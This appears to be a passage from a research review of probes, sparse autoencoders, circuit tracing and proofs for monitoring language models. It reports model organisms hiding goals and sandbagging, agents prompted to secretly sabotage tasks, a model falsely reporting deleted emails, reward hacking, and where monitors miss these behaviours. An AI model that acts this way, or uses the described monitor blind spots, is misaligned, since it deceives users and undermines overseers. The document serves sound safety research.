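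- the Apollo probe, trained in the same way as the 2025 original
- a new "Did-You-Lie" probe, which reads the activations where the model answers yes or no to a follow-up question about whether it lied
- a classifier that uses the model's answer probabilities on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. This agrees with Wu and Wei's result. As in that study, the researchers retrained the three learned detectors on each model.

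For realism, Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms by training two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide something. Some deliberately did badly on maths questions in English, and others held a belief about the user's gender and denied it. They kept only responses in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief, to guard against the reflexes that Smith and colleagues had warned about. They also checked whether the belief affected other tasks. One organism used feminine forms when a user asked it to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

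The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
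| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

These detectors failed even though Cooney and colleagues trained a separate version for every organism, so the fault lay in the methods for building them. Part of the problem was how the threshold was set. The Apollo probe still scored a lie above an honest answer three times in four, but its threshold came from ordinary instruction-following conversations, and at that threshold it was hardly better than guessing.

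Fine-tuning didn't cause every drop. Cooney and colleagues also gave the original models the gender secret through a system prompt, without fine-tuning, and the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did badly. Apparently, neither method could detect this kind of lie even before fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted models, so fine-tuning probably did cause its drop.

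The judge that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms. The comparison favours this judge because the researchers had selected lies whose reasoning revealed the belief.

### Sabotage by agents

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Telling FIBS* with more varied training data and larger probes. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of the transcripts contain a falsehood. In a typical example, an assistant gives a truthful or deceptive answer, the user asks whether it answered accurately, and the assistant says yes or no. The earlier conversation shows which reply is false, so the researchers could label examples without knowing what any particular model believed. They estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong.

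They trained four kinds of probe, each of which read six layers:

- linear probes, one per layer, with their scores averaged
- small neural networks, also one per layer and averaged
- the EFC probe, which combines the layers and measures how their activations vary together from token to token
- the axial probe, a small transformer that combines information across tokens and then across layers.

For Qwen3.5-397B, the linear probes have about 25,000 adjustable numbers in total, and the axial probe has 7.3 million.

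The main test was sabotage by AI agents in two sets of simulated environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. The agent had an ordinary task, and in some runs a system prompt also gave it a hidden one. For example, a user might ask the agent to repay friends for a trip, while the hidden task was to send money to another account. After each action, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" (or a more specific one in BashArena) and scored the activations twice, once with "Yes" filled in as the answer and once with "No". They used the difference between the two scores as the warning signal.

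On SHADE-Arena, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor given the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The probes also used far less compute and kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found evidence of two kinds of transfer. They repeated the recipe on nine models, retraining the probe each time, and it worked much better on large models than on the smallest model in each family. Within each model, they also applied probes trained mostly on artificial conversations to long agent transcripts, without retraining. A trained probe can evidently handle a large change in behaviour as long as it is used on the model it was trained on.

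Larger models didn't improve detection in every case. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the EFC probe caught 14% of the sabotage steps by Qwen3.5-2B and 75% of those by Qwen3.5-27B, but 73% of those by Qwen3.5-397B. On the largest Nemotron-3 model, with 550 billion parameters, the best probe caught only 46%.

The sabotage was also less natural than the setting suggests, because a prompt told the agents to do it. An agent following explicit instructions may represent its hidden task much more clearly than one that gradually began to misbehave without being told to.

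### Denials of a hidden goal

Hollinsworth and colleagues also returned to the setting where the earlier probes had failed. They took seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and trained an eighth. They then asked each organism whether it had a particular goal, sometimes its own and sometimes one it lacked. The answer was usually a denial in both cases. True and false denials can be worded identically, so a monitor that sees only the final text can't tell them apart.

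With the written reasoning removed, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 across the eight organisms. Scores ranged from 0.63 for the organism that underperformed at maths to 0.997 for one that steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider.

Hollinsworth and colleagues made a closer comparison on the seven shared types of organism, this time leaving the reasoning in the text. Their axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe in the earlier work. To see how much of the difference came from the design, they also trained simple linear probes on the same new data, each reading one layer. Four of these, at the deeper layers, had medians between 0.74 and 0.86. The larger design therefore accounts for 0.09 of the 0.19 improvement when compared with the best simple probe, and for all of it when compared with the worst of the four, which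 did no better than the Did-You-Lie probe.

The remaining improvement, 0.11 at most, could come from the new training data, the choice of questions or the choice of honest answers to compare with the lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't separate these effects, so the results don't show that a large, varied dataset is enough by itself. Comparing the earlier paper's balanced accuracies, which were close to chance, with the later paper's AUROCs also exaggerates the difference between their results.

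The new probes are still far from reliable lie detectors. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of the lies. A much simpler method that uses no probe did about as well. The researchers asked the model organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. This method also had a median AUROC of 0.91, and it caught 39% of the lies.

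Detection seems to depend on whether the model is representing its goal at that moment, which could explain the weak result for maths. When the conversation already contained an example of the organism deliberately failing a maths question, the AUROC for its later denials rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Results for the organism with the cloud provider followed a similar pattern. It was trained to have its goal only with business customers, and the AUROC for the same denial fell to 0.75 when the prompt described a customer on the free tier, although it isn't clear that the denial was a lie in that context.

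The most natural test used falsehoods that no safety researcher had planted. Models developed in China often give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and Hollinsworth and colleagues collected such answers from six models. All four kinds of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. However, the test included only answers that a judge considered clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which excludes the hard cases. The probes may also have partly detected the distinctive wording of official positions rather than deception.

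### What a high AUROC can hide

How can a probe with an AUROC above 0.9 miss more than half the lies? AUROC averages performance over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. If T(f) is the share of positive cases a detector catches when it flags a fraction f of the negative cases, then

AUROC = ∫₀¹ T(f) df.

False-alarm rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the range AUROC covers. A detector that caught nothing at rates below 1% and everything above would have an AUROC of 0.99 but be useless to a developer who could accept a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%.

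Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, found a large gap of this kind. They gave nine AI models everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, under pressures such as a corrupted file, a query limit or an order from a project owner. A judge compared each model's report with a log of its actions. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of queries without deleting any emails but reported that it had deleted them all. The share of misleading runs ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

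A probe trained to detect explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on transcripts from Gemini, but its detection rates at low false-alarm rates were much less impressive.

| Share of neutral turns flagged | Share of deceptive transcripts caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

If the scores for deceptive and honest cases followed bell curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.979 would correspond to catching about 71% of deceptive cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. The probe caught only seven of the 37 deceptive transcripts (18.9%), so the tails of the real distribution evidently didn't fit that assumption, though the comparison is rough with so few transcripts.

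The false-alarm rates in the table also understate how often a user of the monitor would see false alarms. Zhang and colleagues counted detections per transcript but false alarms per turn, and the transcripts in their benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest 16-turn transcripts.

The researchers replayed Gemini's transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations rather than Gemini's. The experiment therefore measures how well a probe can detect deception that another model can recognise from the text. It didn't test whether Gemini's own activations would have given a stronger signal.

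AUROC can also understate one monitor's advantage over another at low false-alarm rates. In BashArena, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the EFC probe with Claude Haiku 5.5, acting as a text monitor, on the same steps taken by Qwen3.5-397B. The probe's AUROC was 0.980 and Haiku's was 0.976, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe caught 73% of the sabotage steps and Haiku caught 35%.

Low false-alarm rates matter because dangerous behaviour is presumably rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 73% of harmful conversations but also flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would raise about 73 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. More than 99% of its alarms would be false, so whoever runs the monitor would need an efficient way to sort through them.

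### When the output already gives the answer

A probe with few false alarms may still not be worth using if a simpler check works as well. A small experiment on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the program that scores it, illustrates this. The researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with reinforcement learning to solve arithmetic problems, but planted a bug that made the scoring program accept one particular wrong answer. The prompt also contained that answer, disguised as a previous attempt. Within about five training steps, the model had stopped doing arithmetic and was copying that answer every time.

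A linear probe on the average activation of the generated tokens separated hacked from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998. But comparing the answer with the number in the prompt identified every hack without a probe, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. The probe's AUROC was 0.565 before the model had written anything, when a warning would have been most useful.

The researcher then rewarded answers only if they showed some working. This should have favoured a better-disguised hack, which a probe might have been more useful for detecting. The model never produced one and learned to solve the problems honestly instead. The experiment used one tiny model and single training runs, so we can't infer from it what a capable model would do. It does show that a probe's near-perfect score on a toy hack may reflect information anybody could read from the output.

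In the same experiment, the researcher also measured how compressible the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning were. Training the model with a correct scoring program changed the weights by only about 0.03%, but moved the activations in the last layer by about 25% of their size. Random weight changes of the same size moved the deep activations about a hundredth as much. In the early and middle layers, a single direction accounted for 40–50% of the change in activations, and five directions for 60–77%. So a change produced by reward alone, without any examples of the desired answers, can be almost as concentrated as a planted quirk. It is unknown whether the same holds for broad training of a large model.

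### Probes in production

AI companies have made the most progress with probes for harmful requests. Harmful requests are easier to work with than deception because the evidence is in the text and experts can label it.

In tests for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic researchers trained a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, the model it was meant to protect. They set its threshold so that it would refuse only 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. That is a tenth of the false-alarm rate in most deception research. At this setting, the probe was nearly as robust to attacks as separate language models fine-tuned as classifiers. It stopped improving after about a quarter of the training data, whereas the FIBS probes were still improving when trained on all of theirs.

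The probe's errors were also more independent of the classifiers' errors than the classifiers' errors were of one another, so combining a probe with a classifier caught more attacks than their separate scores would suggest. The researchers suggested using the probe as a first check that takes little compute and passes suspicious conversations to a classifier that takes more.

Google DeepMind has since used probes in public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes how researchers developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of these probes on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, and then tested them on inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

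A standard linear probe, which averages its scores over all the tokens, missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones, though the model was the same and only the input length had changed. Averaging explains most of the failure. If a harmful request takes up 100 tokens out of 900,000, it barely changes the average, however strongly the probe responds to those tokens.

Taking the highest score of any token avoids this dilution, but it gives a long harmless input hundreds of thousands of chances to trigger a false alarm. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the long harmless inputs. As a compromise, the researchers chose a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless inputs, even though they had trained it only on short prompts.

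They also combined this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the probe for the clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Flash. This combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper setting still made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. All these error rates had large uncertainty.

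## Do explanations of features and circuits carry over from small networks?

The ideas and tools have carried over well, but the explanations are less complete for large models. Researchers could account for nearly everything a toy network with five features did. In a production model, researchers using related tools can find some of the steps behind some of the answers. Completeness matters less for using a probe than for showing that a model has no dangerous hidden behaviour, since that behaviour could be in the part nobody has explained.

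### From five features to a production model

To demonstrate superposition in 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks that compress a vector x, with one entry per feature, into a shorter vector Wx and then try to recover the original with

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a vector of learned constants. Each column of W is the direction the network assigns to one feature.

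The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose the features get opposite directions, so W = (1, −1), and b is zero. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 0.8, the output is (0.8, 0), because ReLU changes the second value from −0.8 to 0. The output is also right if only the second feature is active. If both are active, with values of 0.8 and 0.5, the compressed value is 0.3 and the output is (0.3, 0), which is wrong for both features.

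The alternative is to give the whole dimension to the first feature and ignore the second. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, this causes errors on 5% of inputs, compared with 0.25% for opposite directions. If both features are always active, using opposite directions causes errors on every input, while ignoring the less important feature still lets the network represent the other correctly.

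The same trade-off explains why the network with five features and two dimensions dropped three features when all five were usually active. As features became rarer, the network first arranged them in opposite pairs, then placed all five at the corners of a pentagon. Larger toy networks produced tetrahedra and other regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues thought this geometry might be partly peculiar to their toy setting, but superposition suggested a way to interpret real language models. If activations are sums of a few overlapping directions, researchers might be able to learn those directions from the activations alone.

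Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried this on a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons. The neurons themselves were hard to interpret. One responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors. These rebuild each vector x from a few directions in a learned dictionary. If fᵢ is the value of feature i and x̂ is the reconstruction, training minimises

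‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. The dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences.

Another idea from the toy work was to train networks that don't use superposition in the first place. Bricken and colleagues concluded that this wouldn't make language models interpretable, because language models are trained with cross-entropy loss, while the toy networks used squared error. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally likely features that each predict a different next word. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the network predicts that word perfectly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average cross-entropy of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for the first two features, the network always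 guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. So training favours the ambiguous neuron, even without superposition. Under squared error, the two options tie at 0.5.

The autoencoders did scale to a production model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which about 12 million were active in a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, and others responded to security flaws in code or to deception. Templeton and colleagues cautioned that finding a feature for lying doesn't show that the model lies, because a model can represent lying without doing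 it.

It was the method that transferred here, since the researchers trained new autoencoders on the new model. But they had no list of Claude's true features to compare with the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues had already looked for a single number to measure whether an autoencoder was working, and hadn't found a satisfactory one.

### How much of a large model can circuits explain?

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, so researchers try to trace a circuit, the chain of features that influence one another and finally the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) did this with a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but is trained to imitate the computation of the model's feed-forward blocks. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer's block and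 all later ones.

Transcoders imitated Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from October 2024, less accurately than they imitated a small 18-layer model, even when the Haiku transcoders had three times as many features.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

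Reconstruction error was still falling as the transcoders grew, so larger ones might narrow the gap. But even a modest error can affect the output. When the researchers replaced the small model's feed-forward blocks with the transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same only half the time. The test excluded the easiest cases by using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

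To study a single prompt, they therefore add back the transcoder's errors as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and copy the original model's attention patterns. The result matches the original model's output exactly, but only because of these additions, so the match isn't evidence that the features explain the answer. The evidence comes from changing features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

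Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method to examine how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. It also showed a more direct shortcut. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They also found that Haiku sometimes chose a rhyming word before starting the line that would end with it. A probe for a single property would reveal much less than this.

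However, the method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they said even those successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the failures involve computations that researchers already understand in toy models. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model will probably continue with "Sally". Earlier researchers had worked out how a two-layer, attention-only model does this. An attention head attends to a token that previously came after "Aunt" and copies it. Applied to Haiku, the new method shows only that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", because it takes the attention patterns as given. For the same reason, it couldn't explain how Haiku picked the right answer to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War.

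When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Attackers often write unusual prompts on purpose, and an imitation trained on ordinary text will tend to be least accurate on those. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that finding no problem in a model with their methods would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

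They did trace a model organism trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training. But features for those biases were active in every conversation, even when the biases weren't relevant. This resembles the constant shift that Minder and colleagues found in models with planted quirks, and probably made the hidden goal easier to find than one that is active only occasionally.

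Manual work is becoming less of an obstacle. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automatically groups and describes the features in these graphs. It found interpretable circuits on tasks that people had already analysed. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it also found groups of features responsible for a jailbreak that produces harmful advice, and the researchers could steer the model using these groups. Automation makes it feasible to examine many more prompts, but it can't describe a computation that the graph leaves out.

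### Taking the weights apart

A transcoder can reproduce a model's activations by a different route from the one the model takes. Parameter decomposition tries to avoid this by splitting up the model's own weights. In the version by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, each weight matrix becomes a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ,

plus a small remainder. Each piece responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

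A second network estimates which pieces matter for each input. If the estimate is right, removing any combination of the other pieces should leave the model's output unchanged. Testing only the removal of all of them together isn't enough, because two supposedly irrelevant pieces might contribute +5 and −5 to the same value, and the error would only show up when one was removed without the other. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore search during training for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

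Earlier versions of parameter decomposition had recovered known mechanisms in toy models. In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The pieces they found were about as interpretable as transcoder features, and some spanned several attention heads. They also changed how the model predicts emoticons by editing its weights by hand. This is promising because circuit tracing is weakest on attention. But the model is about a thousandth the size of the largest open models in the compressibility measurements above. Parameter decomposition is roughly where sparse autoencoders were in 2023, in that it has produced a convincing result on a small language model but has not yet been tested on a production one.

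### Passing the same tests with random parts

It is hard to tell whether a tool has worked on a large model, because there is no list of the model's true features to check against. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, started with artificial data whose true features were known. Each activation had 100 dimensions and was the sum of about 20 features from a pool of 3,200, or 32 per dimension. Earlier artificial tests typically used only about two features per dimension, which makes the problem easier.

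When every feature was equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features. Another type recovered only 3, although it still explained about 67% of the variance. The researchers then made some features common and others rare, as they are in real models. All four types of autoencoder now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Testing only with equally common features would therefore have greatly overstated how well TopK recovers features under more realistic conditions. We can also infer little about how many of Claude 3 Sonnet's features its dictionary captured from the fact that it explained at least 65% of the variance, and the rare features could include those that matter most for safety.

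Korznikov and colleagues then moved to real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones, in which they fixed some parts at random values or kept the feature directions close to random starting points. If the usual tests measure whether an autoencoder has learned a model's features, the restricted versions should do much worse.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoders | Restricted autoencoders |
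|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The differences are small, but some of the restricted versions were less random than they sound. In one kind, each direction could turn up to about 37 degrees from its starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8), enough for a direction that started at right angles to a feature to reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. The comparison therefore shows that good scores on these tests aren't enough to establish that an autoencoder has found a model's own features, but it doesn't show that trained autoencoders learn nothing.

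Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly in practical comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues list several studies that found they generalise poorly across tasks, including a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues that compared autoencoder features with simple probes. This fits the autoencoders' weak results on model organisms. Researchers who already know what property they want to detect, and have labelled examples of it, may have little reason to learn millions of features first.

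Another check is to randomise the language model instead of the autoencoder. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used it to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the feature. In many settings, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models.

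Even a network with random weights can have features that are easy to describe. A given word normally enters the network as the same vector each time, and random weights scramble this vector without erasing it, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to that one word. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the features' interpretability scores fell to near chance. They also found a difference between trained and random networks that the scores did not reflect. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few words.

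In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check on their one-layer model, and the trained network's scores were clearly different from a random network's. Heap and colleagues found that the random copies scored relatively poorly on the smallest Pythia models, but that the gap narrowed as models grew. So a test of an interpretability tool that is informative on a small model may not be informative on a large one.

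### Are larger networks easier to interpret?

There was some reason to hope that explanations would carry over, because a larger network might have room to give each feature its own neuron. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), with more than 1,900 participants and nine image classifiers. The classifiers ranged in size from GoogLeNet, an almost decade-old model with 6.8 million parameters, to a model with 89 million. For each of 767 units (neurons or similar components), participants saw images that activated the unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then guessed which of two new images would activate it more.

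With real photographs as examples, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for all nine models. Neither larger models nor more training data helped, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Scores fell sharply when the two new images activated the unit at more similar strengths, so 80% overstates how well people understood the units.

The study by Zimmermann and colleagues is only weak evidence against transfer. It found that interpretability neither improved nor collapsed as networks grew, and it tested individual units rather than the features that sparse autoencoders learn. It also revealed a practical problem with moving a method between models. Researchers had mostly tuned the standard technique for generating synthetic example images on GoogLeNet, so Zimmermann and colleagues had to develop a procedure for setting its main parameters on other networks.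 They found no generally accepted version for vision transformers.

### Reasoning steps that aren't in words

Latent reasoning models raise the same questions about explanation. Most reasoning models write their intermediate steps as text, which people can read. A latent reasoning model instead feeds its final-layer activation vector back in as the next input, so its intermediate steps are vectors. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied two designs, Coconut and CODI. They built each on both GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, and gave every model six of these steps.

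They first cut the reasoning short and forced the models to answer. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without any hidden steps as with all of them, whereas models that reasoned in text needed 47–98% of their steps. Earlier researchers had argued that Coconut used its hidden steps on these puzzles to search many possibilities in parallel. Coconut may do some searching when it has the steps, but it evidently doesn't need them to reach its answers.

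On arithmetic word problems, the models did need at least some of the steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each hidden vector into its ten most likely tokens and looked for the numbers of a correct solution in a workable order. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the tokens included 30, 40 and 70 in that order. They found complete solutions for up to 65–93% of correct answers.

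That is encouraging, but both designs learn from written solutions, which probably makes their hidden steps easier to read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a way to extract and check a line of reasoning without knowing the right solution in advance. It worked for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones, and a safety reviewer would often care most about cases where the reasoning went wrong.

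Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, examined what happens as the task gets harder. They trained a three-layer CODI model to start from s₁ = x₁ and repeatedly compute

s_t = s_{t−1} x_t + 1 (mod 50),

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. With two updates, the intermediate value was readable in all six hidden steps. Liang and Pan then corrupted an earlier input and copied in activations from an uncorrupted run. Doing this in the first two hidden steps often restored the right answer, but doing it in later ones had no effect. A value can evidently remain readable at a point where it no longer affects the answer. With four or more updates, only the last one or two intermediate values were reliably readable.

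Liang and Pan attribute this to how compressible the computation itself is. Multiplying by 10 turns both 3 and 8 into 30 (mod 50), so it no longer matters which of the two came before. Of the 50 possible multipliers, 30 merge values in this way. If the inputs are random, the chance that four updates in a row preserve all the earlier information is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. The model can therefore often ignore the early inputs and compute only the last few steps.

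If the modulus is a prime number such as 53, only multiplying by zero loses information, so the answer usually depends on every input. With prime moduli, the readable intermediate values largely disappeared. Accuracy also fell, so this may be partly because the model was no longer computing those values. Liang and Pan saw the same pattern in a second task, where they directly controlled how much information each step discarded. These models are very small, and a larger one might solve the incompressible tasks and still have readable steps. But success on the compressible tasks wouldn't have predicted the results on the incompressible ones.

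### What interpretability teams kept

Interpretability teams at two leading AI companies have since moved away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on practical safety problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now focuses on work likely to help safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

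These decisions don't prove that complete explanations of large models are impossible. Lindsey mainly cites urgency, pointing to recent incidents and to models that solve more problems without visible reasoning. The older tools also remain in use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as valuable and introduces a version that works with averages over whole conversational turns. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its activations into readable text, a method it calls natural language autoencoders.

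The new priorities better suit tools that explain only part of a model. Someone investigating an incident already knows which behaviour needs explaining and can test a proposed cause by changing the relevant features, whereas certifying that a model is safe would require ruling out behaviours that nobody has seen yet.

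## Do mathematical guarantees carry over from small networks?

Guarantees that cover everything a network might do have not carried over to larger networks so far. Unlike a probe or a partial circuit explanation, a proof can rule out behaviour that nobody has seen. But researchers have proved such guarantees only for tiny networks, and the proofs become very long or very weak as networks grow. Standard verification tools can handle much larger networks, but they mostly prove narrower claims, such as that small changes to one image won't change its label.

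### Proving that a transformer can find the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no feed-forward block, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers were right 99.92% of the time.

The researchers then tried to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy over all possible inputs. They devised 102 proof strategies. Each consists of a program that computes a number from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that the model's accuracy can't be below that number. The length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

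The most direct strategy is to run the model on every input. There are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, so this is feasible and gives the exact accuracy. But each extra number in the sequence multiplies the number of inputs by 64, and four numbers was the longest sequence the researchers could test this way. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of 20 tokens.

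A shorter proof requires some understanding of how the model works. Gross and colleagues found that the attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to. They also proved that a transformer of this kind gets a sequence right if it gets a set of simpler sequences right, each with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Checking only the simpler sequences cut the number of operations by a factor of about four million and still guaranteed 95.3% accuracy.

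They used the compressibility of part of the model to shorten some steps further. The attention scores form a 64 × 64 table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the model might attend to. The table's strongest direction was about 620 times as strong as the next, so two lists of 64 numbers describe the table almost completely. The model stores the table as a product of smaller matrices. With a vocabulary of v and a width of d, multiplying these out takes about v²d operations, but finding the strongest direction takes about vd². That saves a factor of v/d, which is 2 in these models but would be about 12 with a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 4,096.

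The rest of the table had no pattern that the researchers could describe briefly, so to keep the proof valid, they had to assume its values were the ones that would hurt accuracy most.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
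| Also use a low-rank description of attention | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Also use one for the direct path from input to output | 2 million | 61.0% |

The low-rank steps weakened the guarantee without reducing the total computation in models this small. One reason is that Gross and colleagues never found a much shorter way to handle the part of the model that copies numbers, so they still had to multiply out its matrices.

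Knowledge of the model did improve the guarantee in other ways. Some components barely vary with one of the numbers in the input, so the researchers could separate out an average before assuming the worst case for the rest. This raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations.

The same strategy also gave tighter bounds on models whose attention tables were closer to having a single direction. For one class of proofs, this closeness accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound. The strategy worked on every random seed, and the researchers checked it on another 604 models with different sequence lengths. But how well it worked depended on how compressible each model was, even among models trained on the same task.

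### How small remainders spoil a proof

The bigger problem is that worst-case errors multiply. Suppose a network multiplies its input by L matrices in turn, and each matrix is a simple part Sᵢ plus a remainder Rᵢ. Let the size of a matrix be the most it can stretch a vector, and suppose that each simple part has size at most 1 and each remainder at most ε. Expanding the product (S₁ + R₁)(S₂ + R₂)…(S_L + R_L) gives 2^L terms, and all but one of them contain a remainder. The total error from ignoring the remainders is therefore at most

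(1 + ε)^L − 1.

With ε = 0.1 and ten layers, this is 1.59, so if the simple parts predict an output of size 1, the bound allows an error larger than the output. With 50 layers, it allows an error of about 116.

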